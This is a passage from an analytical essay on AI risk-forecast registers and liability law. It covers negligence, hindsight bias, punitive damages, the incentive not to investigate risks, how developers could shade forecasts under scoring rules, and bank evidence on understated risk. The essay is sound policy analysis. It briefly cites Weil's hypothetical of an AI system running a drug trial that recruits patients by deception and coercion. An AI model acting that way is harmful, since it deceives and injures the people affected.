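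If the developer had left grid attacks off its list, that wouldn't prove the attacks were unforeseeable. The jury would probably judge the omission by what other developers had listed.

### The Hand formula

Whether it was careless to leave out the filter depends on what the filter would have cost and prevented. Judge Learned Hand expressed this comparison in algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a dispute over a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore. If P is the probability of an injury, L is its cost and B is the burden of taking precautions, a defendant is negligent when

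B < P × L

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so the useful comparison is between the cost of a precaution and the expected harm it would have avoided:

B < (P without the precaution − P with it) × L

To apply this to the grid attack, a court or an expert witness has to put a dollar value on 1,100 deaths. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at $9.1 million (Viscusi 2015, *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*), a figure it derives from the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. At that value, the deaths amount to a loss of about $10 billion.

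| Recorded chance of the attack | Expected harm | Harm avoided by the $2 million filter | Does leaving it out look negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 million | $5 million | Yes |
| 0.04% | $4 million | $2 million | Break-even |
| 0.01% | $1 million | $0.5 million | No |

The result changes at 0.04%, and estimates of rare disasters can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The way a developer combines its staff's opinions could also decide the case. Suppose half its analysts say 0.01% and half say 0.1%. The ordinary average is 0.055%, so the filter would avoid $2.75 million of expected harm and be worth buying. The geometric mean, which forecasters often use for small probabilities, is about 0.032%, so the filter would avoid only $1.6 million and not be worth buying. The ordinary average is the right one to use because the formula multiplies probability by loss. A register should therefore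 require that average, or the whole range of opinions.

The dollar value assigned to a death matters just as much. Viscusi notes that the government's figure is roughly ten times a worker's lost earnings, which make up much of what courts award for a death. If the developer had used lost earnings, the 1,100 deaths would have been valued at about $1 billion. Even at a 0.1% chance of an attack, the filter would have avoided only $0.5 million of expected harm, and leaving it out would have looked reasonable.

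A recorded probability can also hurt the case of the victims' families. They have to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the deaths, and normally they must show that this is more likely than not. A filter that halves the risk would have had a 50% chance of preventing this attack, which falls just short. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax this requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. In the *Zuchowicz* case, Judge Guido Calabresi allowed a finding of causation where an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely and that kind of accident then happened. Without such a rule, the forecast that helps the families prove negligence could also make them lose on causation.

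Scholars disagree about whether a developer can be liable for negligence if no filter was available. Gabriel Weil argues that a developer that has taken every known precaution can't be, because a court can't identify anything more it should have done. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. On his view, a developer that recorded a 1% chance of disaster and released its model anyway might have to justify the release to a jury. A recorded forecast would help plaintiffs much more if courts agreed with him.

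Jurors may never see this algebra. Under California's standard instruction on negligence, which contains no formula, they consider how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. Experts and lawyers would have to present the calculation, and jurors could give it as much weight as they liked.

### Judging the number after the disaster

Jurors would also know that the attack had happened, which would make it hard for them to judge how likely it had seemed. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested this with 76 Stanford undergraduates and an invented story about a drawbridge in Duluth. Some of the students, acting as a planning committee, decided whether the city should pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the bridge in winter, when ice or debris caught beneath it might cause a $1 million flood. The others, acting as jurors, heard almost the same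 evidence but were told that the city had refused to hire the operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. Both groups were told to apply the Hand formula, which made the precaution worthwhile if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

Of the 25 students on the committee, 6 (24%) would have hired the operator. Of the 51 jurors, 29 (57%) held the city liable for not hiring one. In half of the trials, the judge warned jurors about hindsight and asked them to think of ways events could have turned out differently. This made almost no difference. 56% of those jurors held the city liable, compared with 58% of the others.

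The students worked alone, heard no instruction on the burden of proof and were not a typical jury, but later studies had similar results. Reid Hastie and Viscusi found a strong hindsight effect among people judging a railway company's precautions, although judges were less susceptible than jurors. In 2021, Niek Strohmaier and colleagues reported a similar bias in judgments of company directors. Scholars disagree more about what the law should do. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert disputes Hastie and Viscusi's argument that juries are unfit to set punitive damages.

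People can be right to change their estimate of a risk after an accident, because the accident is evidence about the risk. Suppose a juror thinks it equally likely that the yearly chance of a flood is 5% or 15%, an average of 10%. After a flood in the bridge's first winter, 15% becomes three times as likely as 5%, and the average rises to 12.5%. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, criticises courts for failing to consider systematically when outcomes are useful evidence of this kind. But negligence depends on what the city could have known when it refused to hire the operator, before the flood. With a dated forecast, the jury could more easily conclude that the true risk was higher than the forecast without also concluding that the defendant should have known this.

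It is less clear that a written forecast would reduce the bias itself. Kamin and Rachlinski's jurors saw a memorandum warning of a flood, but it gave no probability. They also heard that the river had reached dangerous levels in only 5 of the previous 60 years, or about 8%, and had never risen as high as the new bridge. Most still put the chance of a flood above 10%, so statistics from before the event evidently did not correct their judgement.

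On the other hand, many of the students' estimates clustered near the 10% cut-off, so a number presented prominently at trial seems to influence people. A recorded 0.1% might hold jurors' estimates down in the same way. In the earlier experiments that reduced hindsight bias, people generally had to write out reasons why events might have gone differently. A register that contained the developer's reasoning as well as its number might help similarly, because the jury would have an account, written at the time, of why the attack had seemed unlikely.

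### Punishing a company for analysing the risk

Even jurors who accept the forecast may hold it against the developer. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors over severe burns to people in a Chevrolet Malibu. Viscusi (2000) explains in *Corporate Risk Analysis* that the jury did so partly because the company had compared the risk of such fires with the cost of changing the design.

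A South Carolina jury had earlier awarded $250 million in punitive damages against Chrysler after a six-year-old boy was thrown from a minivan and died. The company had considered a stronger door latch, which would have cost $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents per vehicle. Viscusi suggests that jurors in such cases compare the 50 cents with the child's death, rather than the total cost of the change with all the harm it would be expected to prevent. A federal appeals court threw out the Chrysler award in 2001, and the trial judge cut the other award to about $1.1 billion.

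Viscusi surveyed almost 500 people eligible for jury service to test whether the analysis itself provokes jurors. They read versions of a car accident case that varied whether and how the company had analysed the risk. They awarded punitive damages more often when the company had weighed risk against cost, and even a sound analysis did not protect it. They also set larger penalties for companies that put a higher value on human life, as government agencies do. Viscusi thinks jurors used that value as a starting point for the award.

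In our example, a developer that valued each death at $9.1 million might therefore face larger punitive damages than one that valued it at $900,000, even though the higher value would justify more precautions.

Viscusi (2002) again found that mock jurors punished companies for balancing risk against cost, but the awards varied with how the company presented its analysis, which offers some hope for carefully written forecasts. However, the jurors were unable or unwilling to follow a set of model jury instructions. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi reports that jurors' errors were greatest for unlikely accidents with large losses, the kind that AI developers would be forecasting. A sample of state judges made fewer errors.

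This evidence warrants caution because survey respondents don't hear witnesses or spend days arguing with other jurors. In Exxon's 2008 appeal against a punitive award, the US Supreme Court declined to rely on a book of mock-jury research that Viscusi had co-written, because Exxon had funded part of the research. The experiments also concern companies that calculated whether a safety improvement was worth the money. A forecast that gives only a probability doesn't put a price on a life, and that price seems to be what offends people most.

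The reaction to Ford's Pinto shows how hard it would be to separate the two. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, recalls the outrage at the news that Ford had rejected an $11 safety change because of such an analysis. Ford's document had put the cost of the change at $137 million and its benefits at $49.5 million, valuing a death at $200,000. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz later showed that Ford had written the document for a federal regulator, that it was about fires when cars roll over, and that the jury in the best-known Pinto trial never saw it. The public nevertheless came to see it as Ford's reason for selling a dangerous car. A developer could expect a similar reaction if it had recorded a forecast of 1,100 deaths and not bought a $2 million filter.

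### Damages for a disaster that did not happen

Weil has a different reason for wanting courts to use the risk of catastrophe in setting punitive damages. Compensation can't deter a developer from risking a disaster so large that it would bankrupt the company or leave no working courts. He therefore proposes that courts charge developers for that risk when their models cause a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

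*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a drug trial and recruits patients through deception and coercion. A hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Divided among the hundred patients, that would give each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

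The general formula, which Weil gives in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is

punitive damages for one plaintiff = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm too large for anyone to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm that the developer's conduct was expected to cause. EP measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and EA is the average of this measure over all compensable harms. EP is 1 if halving the risk of the plaintiff's injury also halves the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by only 10%. In the drug trial, each patient suffers one hundredth of the compensable harm and EP equals EA, so each receives one hundredth of $2 billion.

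The hardest part is estimating N. Weil defines it as the figure a reasonable person would have reached at the time of training or deployment, with the information the developer had or should have had. Experts may use the accident to decide which paths to catastrophe to examine, but they must not raise their estimates because of it. The Duluth experiment suggests that people find this difficult. A forecast from before release would give the jury a figure that the accident could not have influenced, though the jury would still have to decide whether the figure was reasonable.

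The forecast might also help plaintiffs prove the malice or recklessness that courts usually require for punitive damages. Weil thinks they will seldom be able to do so in AI cases. If a developer recorded a 0.2% chance of catastrophe and released its system without an obvious safeguard, plaintiffs would have much better evidence that it knowingly disregarded the risk. But the award in the drug trial would be 200 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards far above nine times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution. Weil says state courts or legislatures could reform the rule on recklessness, but a state can't override that constitutional limit.

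The proposal also works only if smaller accidents are much more common than catastrophes. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 smaller accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times larger than the greatest loss a company could insure, but only ten times larger if there are ten. The discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* raises the concern that companies will prevent the smaller accidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk. Weighting damages by EP is meant to discourage this, but it requires an estimate of EP as well.

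Under this scheme, every tenth of a percentage point in the developer's forecast could add $1 billion to its bill, which would give it a strong reason to record a lower number.

### The reward for not looking

A developer worried about this might prefer not to investigate the risk. Steven Shavell's 1992 paper *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* analyses this incentive. In his model, a company that must pay for all the harm it causes has good reason to find out how dangerous its product is. Under a negligence rule, its incentive depends on whether courts judge it by what it knew or by what it should have found out.

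In the grid attack example, suppose a $300,000 study would reveal the 0.1% risk. If courts considered only what the developer knew, it could skip the study and owe nothing. Doing the study would force it to buy the $2 million filter or face expected damages of $10 million. Learning about the risk would therefore cost it at least $2.3 million, even though the filter would avoid $5 million of expected harm. If courts also considered what the developer should have known, skipping the study would expose it to the same $10 million, so paying for the study and filter would be much cheaper.

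American courts consider what a defendant should have known, so in theory ignorance is no defence. In practice, the families would have to hire experts to prove what a study would have found if someone had done it. If that proof is expensive enough, the defendant can still be better off not having done the study.

Compulsory publication might make this worse. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell compared compulsory with voluntary disclosure of product risks in 2012. Compulsory disclosure lets consumers act on the information companies already have. But under negligence, companies may investigate more if they can keep bad results to themselves, and this can leave society better off. A law requiring developers to publish their forecasts should therefore also require them to make forecasts, and to do a minimum amount of testing first, so that they can't avoid bad results by not looking for them.

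Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is especially serious for frontier AI. A developer that investigates a risk can cite the investigation as evidence of reasonable care, but it also gives plaintiffs evidence that the model can cause the harm and that the company knew. That evidence can lead to punitive damages as well as compensation. Makers of drugs, chemicals and cars face similar pressures, but regulators can require them to test or disclose. Society is also unusually dependent on AI developers to discover risks, because they employ most of the people who could do so. European and Californian rules now require some assessment of these risks.

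Viscusi gives General Motors as an example of what can follow. In 2014, the company was fined $35 million for failing to report a faulty ignition switch linked to 13 deaths. A 315-page report by its own investigators mentions no safety study of the switch or of any other part of its vehicles. Employees were told to avoid words such as "defect". Viscusi attributes this culture largely to earlier verdicts against carmakers that had analysed their risks. This is plausible, but a company can have many other reasons to avoid bad news about its products, including the cost of a recall.

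*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues the opposite, that thorough safety records reduce a responsible developer's liability. It cites research in which judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear field said that good documentation can significantly reduce liability and make insurance easier to obtain. This evidence weighs against Viscusi's surveys, but it may not apply to AI developers, because nuclear operators in the United States have a statutory cap on their liability and a regulator that inspects them. Both views could be right about different companies. A record of the risk would help a developer's case before a jury if the developer then bought the filter, but would hurt it if the developer did nothing.

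Strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was careful, might not solve the problem. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a company under strict liability has no reason to hide what it knows, since it will pay either way. Ramakrishnan objects that evidence of culpability would still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for suffering. The developer would also have more reason to avoid evidence that its AI system caused the harm, because causation would be the main issue left to dispute. It might, for instance, publish the system's weights so that nobody could trace an attack through its logs. A model bill drafted by the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, would impose strict liability on frontier developers but leave negligence claims in place, so developers would face both sets of incentives.

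### Protecting an honest forecast, and who pays

Legislators could change what happens to a developer that records a forecast, or to one that doesn't. The table shows how five options would apply to the developer that recorded a 0.1% chance of a grid attack.

| Option | Can the jury see the 0.1%? | Can the public see it before the attack? | What the developer gains by recording it |
|---|---|---|---|
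| Safe harbour like that in securities law | Yes | Yes | No liability for an honest forecast that proves wrong |
| Ban on using it to justify punitive damages | Yes, to decide negligence | Yes | No punishment for having analysed the risk |
| Evidentiary privilege | No | Only if the law also requires publication | The forecast can't help the families in court |
| Sealed deposit with a regulator | If the court opens it | No | No bad publicity before an accident |
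| Extra damages for failing to forecast | Yes | If the register is public | Lower damages than it would owe without a forecast |

The securities-law safe harbour comes from the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 and protects companies from private lawsuits over forecasts, such as predicted earnings, that turn out to be wrong. A company qualifies if it labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could change the result. It also qualifies if the plaintiff can't prove that the company knew the statement was false. The protection doesn't cover initial public offerings, when a company first sells shares to the public and investors have little history to judge its promises by. A similar rule for AI could exclude the first release of a new kind of model, for much the same reason.

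In a 2001 paper, Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson studied how the law affected computer and pharmaceutical companies. After it passed, more of them forecast their earnings and sales, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was larger for companies at greater risk of being sued, and the forecasts did not become noticeably less accurate. This is encouraging evidence that legal protection can produce more disclosure, but the study compares two periods, and the later one was a boom in technology shares, when companies had plenty of good news to forecast.

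The AI case also differs in an important way. A shareholder sues because the forecast was wrong, while the families in our example would use the forecast because it was right about the danger. The developer mainly fears that the 0.1% will be used to prove it knew, and protecting honest errors would not address that fear. Copying the securities rule would therefore do victims very little harm, but it would probably not persuade many developers to record alarming numbers.

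A narrower protection would deal with Viscusi's findings more directly. He proposes that companies shouldn't face punitive damages simply because they examined a risk thoroughly. A judge could let the families use the 0.1% to prove negligence but not to argue that the developer was callous for calculating it. Victims would keep their compensation but lose some punitive awards. The public would lose some deterrence, particularly against a developer that recorded a high risk and ignored it, so the protection shouldn't cover a developer that failed to take a precaution its own figures clearly justified. But jurors would still see the number, and instructions did little to change their behaviour in either Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment or Viscusi's.

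An evidentiary privilege would keep the recorded probability out of the lawsuit altogether. American law already gives similar protection to some road safety information. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), a man sued a county in Washington State after his wife died at a dangerous junction. The county had already applied twice for federal money to improve the junction. The US Supreme Court upheld a federal law that bars plaintiffs from using information, such as accident reports, that local governments compile for such applications. Plaintiffs can still obtain the same reports from agencies that collected them for other purposes.

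That case illustrates the drawback of a privilege fairly well. Local governments can look for dangerous junctions without supplying evidence against themselves, which may make future drivers safer, but people already injured lose some of the best evidence of what the government knew. For AI, a privilege would also defeat the main purpose of the register, since a developer could record a 0.1% probability of an attack and later tell a jury that it had thought the attack practically impossible. The privilege should at least end once a developer makes a claim that contradicts its own forecast. Courts have been reluctant to create a general privilege for companies' safety reviews without a statute, partly because companies have other good reasons to carry them out.

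Sealed deposit is a better compromise. The developer would give its forecast to a regulator, which would keep it confidential until a serious accident, a court order or a fixed date. To show that nobody had altered the file, the developer could publish its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text that would almost certainly change if anyone edited a single character. The developer would first need to add a long random string to the file, or an outsider could calculate the code for each likely percentage and see which one matched.

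Victims would get the forecast only after they had been hurt, and someone whose injury never led to a lawsuit might not see it for years. Customers couldn't use it to choose a safer model, and outside experts couldn't challenge an unreasonable forecast before release. The regulator would have to do that for them. A statute would also have to settle whether plaintiffs could demand the developer's own copy. Otherwise, lawyers could obtain the forecast while it was still sealed from journalists. The EU's Code of Practice already works partly this way, since developers' full risk estimates go only to the AI Office.

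Lawmakers could also increase liability for developers that stay silent about risks. Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer should owe more than full compensation for wrongfully injuring someone if it failed to discover and disclose the incident, or if it had not employed independent experts to investigate such risks. He suggests that after a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for not having employed those experts. He also considers penalties for failing to use a precaution that a comparable developer had used. The extra compensation he proposes concerns harm that has already happened, but a legislature could extend it to a developer that had never forecast a failure on a regulator's list.

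The extra damages for recording nothing would have to outweigh the legal risk of recording a forecast. Suppose victims with a $10 million claim win 40% of the time without a forecast and 60% of the time with one. Recording the forecast then raises the developer's expected payment from $4 million to $6 million. Damages against a developer that had recorded nothing would have to be at least 1.5 times the normal amount to remove the financial advantage of not recording. Victims would benefit from this rule, but developers might fill the register with hurried, defensive entries, and small developers would bear a disproportionate share of the cost.

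Even without new legislation, courts could give developers some reason to make forecasts. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 ruling that a tugboat without a working radio receiver was not run with reasonable care, even though most tugs lacked one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could save. A judge might similarly let a jury find a developer careless for never having estimated how often its safeguards would fail. That argument would get easier to make as more developers recorded forecasts.

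None of these penalties would much affect a developer that expected a catastrophe to bankrupt it anyway. Ramakrishnan doubts that changes to liability can fully correct the incentive not to investigate risks. He wants the law to require developers to investigate, with independent experts or officials checking the work before anyone is hurt. Under such a law, at least one of these reviewers would read a sealed forecast before release and could ask why the developer had left out a $2 million filter.

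## Why a developer might shade its forecast, and what banks did

A developer that expects jurors or reporters to use its forecast against it may report a lower probability than it believes. Shading means reporting a probability that differs from one's true belief because of how others will receive it. A simple model can be used to estimate how large the shading might be and when a developer would shade up instead of down. The best evidence of what companies do comes from banks, because regulators have spent decades comparing banks' own risk forecasts with the results.

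### The cost of a high number

Suppose a developer believes that a failure has probability p and records r. A regulator grades the forecast with the Brier score and charges the developer w for each unit of that score. Bad publicity costs the developer another c × r, so a forecast twice as high does twice the damage. (Legal exposure is part of c.) The developer's expected cost is

w[(r − p)² + p(1 − p)] + c·r

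This is lowest where its slope is zero, at 2w(r − p) + c = 0, so the developer records

r = p − c/(2w)

Even a small publicity cost can lead a developer to shade its forecast. Suppose a completely wrong forecast, with a Brier score of 1, costs the developer $100 million, and each percentage point of risk it admits to costs $30,000 in bad publicity. Then c is $3 million and c/(2w) is 1.5 percentage points, so a developer that believes the risk is 2% records 0.5%. This saves it $45,000 in publicity costs and adds $22,500 to its expected penalty. If each percentage point cost $40,000, it would record zero.

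The reduction is the same number of percentage points whatever the developer believes. A belief of 30% becomes 28.5%, which hardly matters, but 1% becomes zero. The Brier score therefore protects forecasts of rare and serious failures the least. To keep the shading below a tenth of a percentage point, w would have to be at least 500 times c, so the regulator in the example would have to charge $1.5 billion for a completely wrong forecast.

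Under the logarithmic score, the same steps give

−p/r + (1 − p)/(1 − r) + c/w = 0

For small probabilities the middle term is close to 1, so

r ≈ p/(1 + c/w)

This forecast is too low but never zero, because a developer that forecasts zero risks an infinite penalty. The table shows what a developer would record if it believes the risk is 2%.

| c/w | Forecast under the Brier score | Forecast under the logarithmic score |
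|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.5% | 1.98% |
| 0.03 | 0.5% | 1.94% |
| 0.04 | 0 | 1.92% |
| 1 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5% |

A developer would have to care about publicity about a hundred times as much under the logarithmic score as under the Brier score to lower its forecast to 0.5%. Shading under the logarithmic score is also proportional, so a list of failures stays in the right order of likelihood. This is a strong reason for a register to use the logarithmic score. But the score sets an infinite penalty when a failure forecast at zero happens, and no regulator can collect that, because a company can't lose more than it has. Once the penalty reaches its ceiling, lowering the forecast further doesn't increase it, and a forecast of zero can become attractive again.

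The cost of publicity may also jump at a threshold. Suppose newspapers ignored any forecast below 1%, and a forecast of 1% or more cost the developer $1 million. With w at $100 million, a developer that believed the risk was 10% would do best to record 0.99%, because its expected penalty for the error would be about $810,000, less than the $1 million it avoided. Any rule triggered when a developer's own forecast reaches a fixed number would create the same temptation.

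### When the safe course is to list everything

A regulator or court might instead punish a developer only for failures that it left off its list or rated as unlikely. With no penalty for overestimating, the developer would then have reason to list every conceivable failure and give each a high probability. This is the overestimation that Chan warned about, and readers would learn about as little from the register as they do from the long list of risks in a share prospectus.

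The model can include this as well. Suppose that when a failure occurs, the developer pays an extra d × (1 − r), so that it pays most if it had called the failure impossible. The best forecast becomes

r = p + (d·p − c)/(2w)

The developer overstates the risk if d·p is greater than c and understates it if d·p is less. With w and d at $100 million and c at $3 million, the two pressures balance at p = 3%. A developer that believes the risk is 10% records 13.5%, and one that believes it is 1% records zero. The same rules can therefore make a company overstate the probability of common failures and understate the probability of rare ones. If nobody grades accuracy, w is zero, and the developer records 100% when d·p exceeds c and zero when it doesn't.

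Exaggerating a risk is fairly easy to detect, but understating it is harder. Suppose a developer correctly believes that each of 50 independent failures has a 2% chance of happening, so about one will happen. If it records 20% for each, it has predicted about ten. If it records 0.2% for each, it has predicted almost none, but a single failure could be bad luck.

### Vague words and familiar numbers

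If a developer can choose the form of its forecast, using a word such as "low" is easier than shading a number. The word attracts few headlines and can't be given a Brier score, so it reduces both c and w. The developer can also wait until it knows what happened to decide what the word meant.

A very broad range has a similar effect, but it can be scored. For a range that should contain the true value 80% of the time, one proper scoring rule sets a penalty equal to the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it. The invented entry for a coding agent gave 15 to 110 failures per million, a width of 95. If the true rate turned out to be 150, the penalty would be 95 + 10 × 40 = 495. A developer that had forecast 0 to 1,000 would get a penalty of 1,000, even though its range contained the true rate. A register should therefore accept ranges but not words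 that can't be scored.

Reputation can distort forecasts even when nobody cares whether the number is high or low. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), by the economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen, analyses forecasters who want others to think them well informed. Suppose the industry expects a failure rate of 10 per million and one developer's tests indicate 50. If both sources are equally reliable, the developer's honest forecast is 30. That is also its best guess at what auditors will find, so to look well informed, it wants readers to believe its tests indicated 30. A developer whose tests did indicate 30 would honestly forecast 20, halfway between 10 and 30. The developer therefore reports 20, which is closer to the industry's expectation than its honest forecast is.

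Shading a forecast towards the consensus works only if readers assume that forecasts are honest. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that when readers understand the incentive to shade, forecasts no longer lean towards the consensus but become less precise. This may partly explain why companies that describe risk voluntarily prefer a few broad categories.

In a contest where only the best forecaster wins, forecasters have the opposite incentive. They exaggerate their differences because anyone who agrees with ten rivals has to share the credit. An outside forecaster trying to make a name might therefore publish an alarming number, while a developer with an established business would probably stay close to its competitors' forecasts. Members of monetary policy committees, who also publish forecasts, may have both motives.

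### How regulators check banks' forecasts

Banks that trade shares, bonds and currencies forecast their own losses every day. A bank's value at risk (VaR) at the 99% level is the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Regulators use the figure to decide how much shareholder money, or capital, the bank needs to absorb losses. A higher VaR requires more capital, which is expensive, so the bank has a reason to report less risk than it sees.

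The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set out a check on this temptation. Each day, the bank compared its trading result with the VaR it had calculated the evening before. A loss larger than the VaR was an "exception". Every quarter, the bank counted its exceptions over the past year (about 250 trading days). An accurate model should produce two or three. The basic capital requirement was three times the ten-day VaR, and the multiplier rose with the number of exceptions.

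The last three columns of the table give the chance that a model will land in each zone if its VaR really covers 99%, 98% or 97% of days.

| Zone | Exceptions | Multiplier | 99% (accurate) | 98% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 3.40 to 3.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

The committee acknowledged that no single cut-off for this test would catch most bad models without also rejecting many good ones. It therefore created a middle zone in which the bank has to show that its model is sound, and wrote that it did not want to punish banks for bad luck.

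A bank could still gain from understating its risk. If trading results follow a bell curve, a bank whose VaR covers only 98% of days is understating its VaR by about 12%, and it has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. Even if the supervisor applied every increase in full, the bank's average multiplier would be about 3.32, compared with 3.05 for an honest bank, which sometimes lands in the yellow zone by chance. Multiplying 3.32 by the understated VaR gives a requirement about 4% below the honest bank's. Extra scrutiny could easily cancel that small gain, but the bank benefits immediately and any penalty comes later.

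### Canadian banks that reported too much risk

The first study to use named banks' daily figures nevertheless found that banks overstated their risk. Perignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, took daily VaR and trading results from the annual reports of Canada's six largest commercial banks. They expected 74 exceptions over 7,354 trading days and found two, a gap that luck can't plausibly explain. They estimate that the banks overstated their VaR by 19% to 79%.

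Perignon and colleagues attribute the banks' overstatement of risk to several causes, including extreme caution and a technical error, so it was only partly a choice. When the banks added up the risks of their different businesses, they allowed too little for the fact that losses in one often coincide with gains in another.

The finding may also depend on the period. In an unpublished dissertation, *Value at Risk Disclosures*, Alkhub (2011) used data from 2001 to 2010 for two of the same banks, the Royal Bank of Canada and the Bank of Montreal, and concluded that they did not overstate VaR. This is weak evidence, but those years include the financial crisis, when other banks' VaR forecasts were far too low.

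### Banks that were short of capital

In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) asked whether a bank had more exceptions after its capital fell. They studied 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Europe and Canada from 2002 to 2013. Their main sample has 497 observations, each covering one bank in one quarter.

An honest bank should have exceptions on 1% of days whatever risks it takes, because it should report a higher VaR when it takes more risk. Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and removed the effects of anything that hit all the banks in a given quarter, such as a market crash. When a bank's capital ratio was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter, compared with an average of 0.54 per quarter. They roughly estimate that such a bank understated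 its VaR by about 20%, and so held a fifth less capital against trading losses than it should have.

The banks overstated risk in calm years and understated it in the crisis. They averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013, whereas an accurate model would have averaged 0.63. The two errors almost cancelled out, so the banks looked well calibrated over the whole period. An auditor who pooled ten years of an AI developer's forecasts could likewise mistake offsetting errors for good calibration. The link between lower capital and more exceptions was also strongest during the crisis. In the quarter after Lehman Brothers collapsed, a bank with a capital ratio one standard deviation lower had 4.35 more exceptions.

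The banks with falling capital may simply have had bad models that the crisis exposed. To separate the effect of incentives from that of bad modeling, Begley and colleagues used the border between the green and yellow zones. A bank expects roughly one exception a quarter by chance. A bank with three exceptions in the past three quarters can still hope to stay green, so it has reason to be careful. A bank with four should expect to turn yellow anyway, and one more exception will do it less harm. Banks on the green side averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, and those on the yellow side averaged 2.38. Among banks with two to seven recent exceptions, the figures were 0.50 and 2.48.

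This supports the incentive explanation, but not conclusively. Exceptions tend to come in runs, so a bank with five recent exceptions probably has a worse model, or a more turbulent market, than a bank with two. Only 24 of the 445 observations in this test were on the yellow side of the border, which makes it hard to distinguish a sudden jump at the border from a steady rise across it. The relationship with capital is better established.

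A bank could produce these errors without falsifying a figure, through choices such as how many years of prices to feed into its model and how much weight to give the latest ones. Begley and colleagues found that when a bank was short of capital, its VaR responded less to recent market volatility. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that banks with little capital chose less conservative methods of calculating VaR. Each choice might be defensible, which would make it hard to prove that a bank had shaded its forecast deliberately.

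### German banks' default probabilities

Trading losses appear within a day, but a bad loan forecast may take years to become apparent, which makes loans a closer match for most AI harms. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022) examined forecasts of the probability that a borrower will default within a year.

From 2007, German banks could use their own estimates of this probability to set the capital they held against each loan, with a lower estimate meaning less capital. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the study adopted the system. The supervisor approved their models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates affected its capital for some loans but not others.

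Behn and colleagues compared default estimates for companies that had borrowed from at least two of the 45 banks, where one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement and the other's did not yet. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default in the same year, so their estimates should have matched on average. The estimates that affected capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower. For a typical borrower, this reduced the capital required by 12.5% to 17.5%.

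The results for whole portfolios point the same way.

| Loans from the 45 banks, 2008 to 2012 | Estimate affected capital | Estimate did not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

If the banks had used actual default rates, their required capital for these loans would have been €34.7 billion, or 76%, higher. The banks charged higher interest rates on the loans they had reported as safer, which suggests that someone inside them knew those loans were riskier than reported.

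Even so, Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud. Estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when those loans moved into the new system. The bias was concentrated in loans made after the reform. In 2010, estimates for loans issued in the 12 months after the reform fell short of actual defaults by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans issued in the 12 months before it. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for meeting it. Loan officers may have stopped passing on doubts that would have made a loan more expensive.

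Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, similarly found that when several banks made a loan together, the banks with less capital reported lower risk for it.

### Why the errors ran in opposite directions

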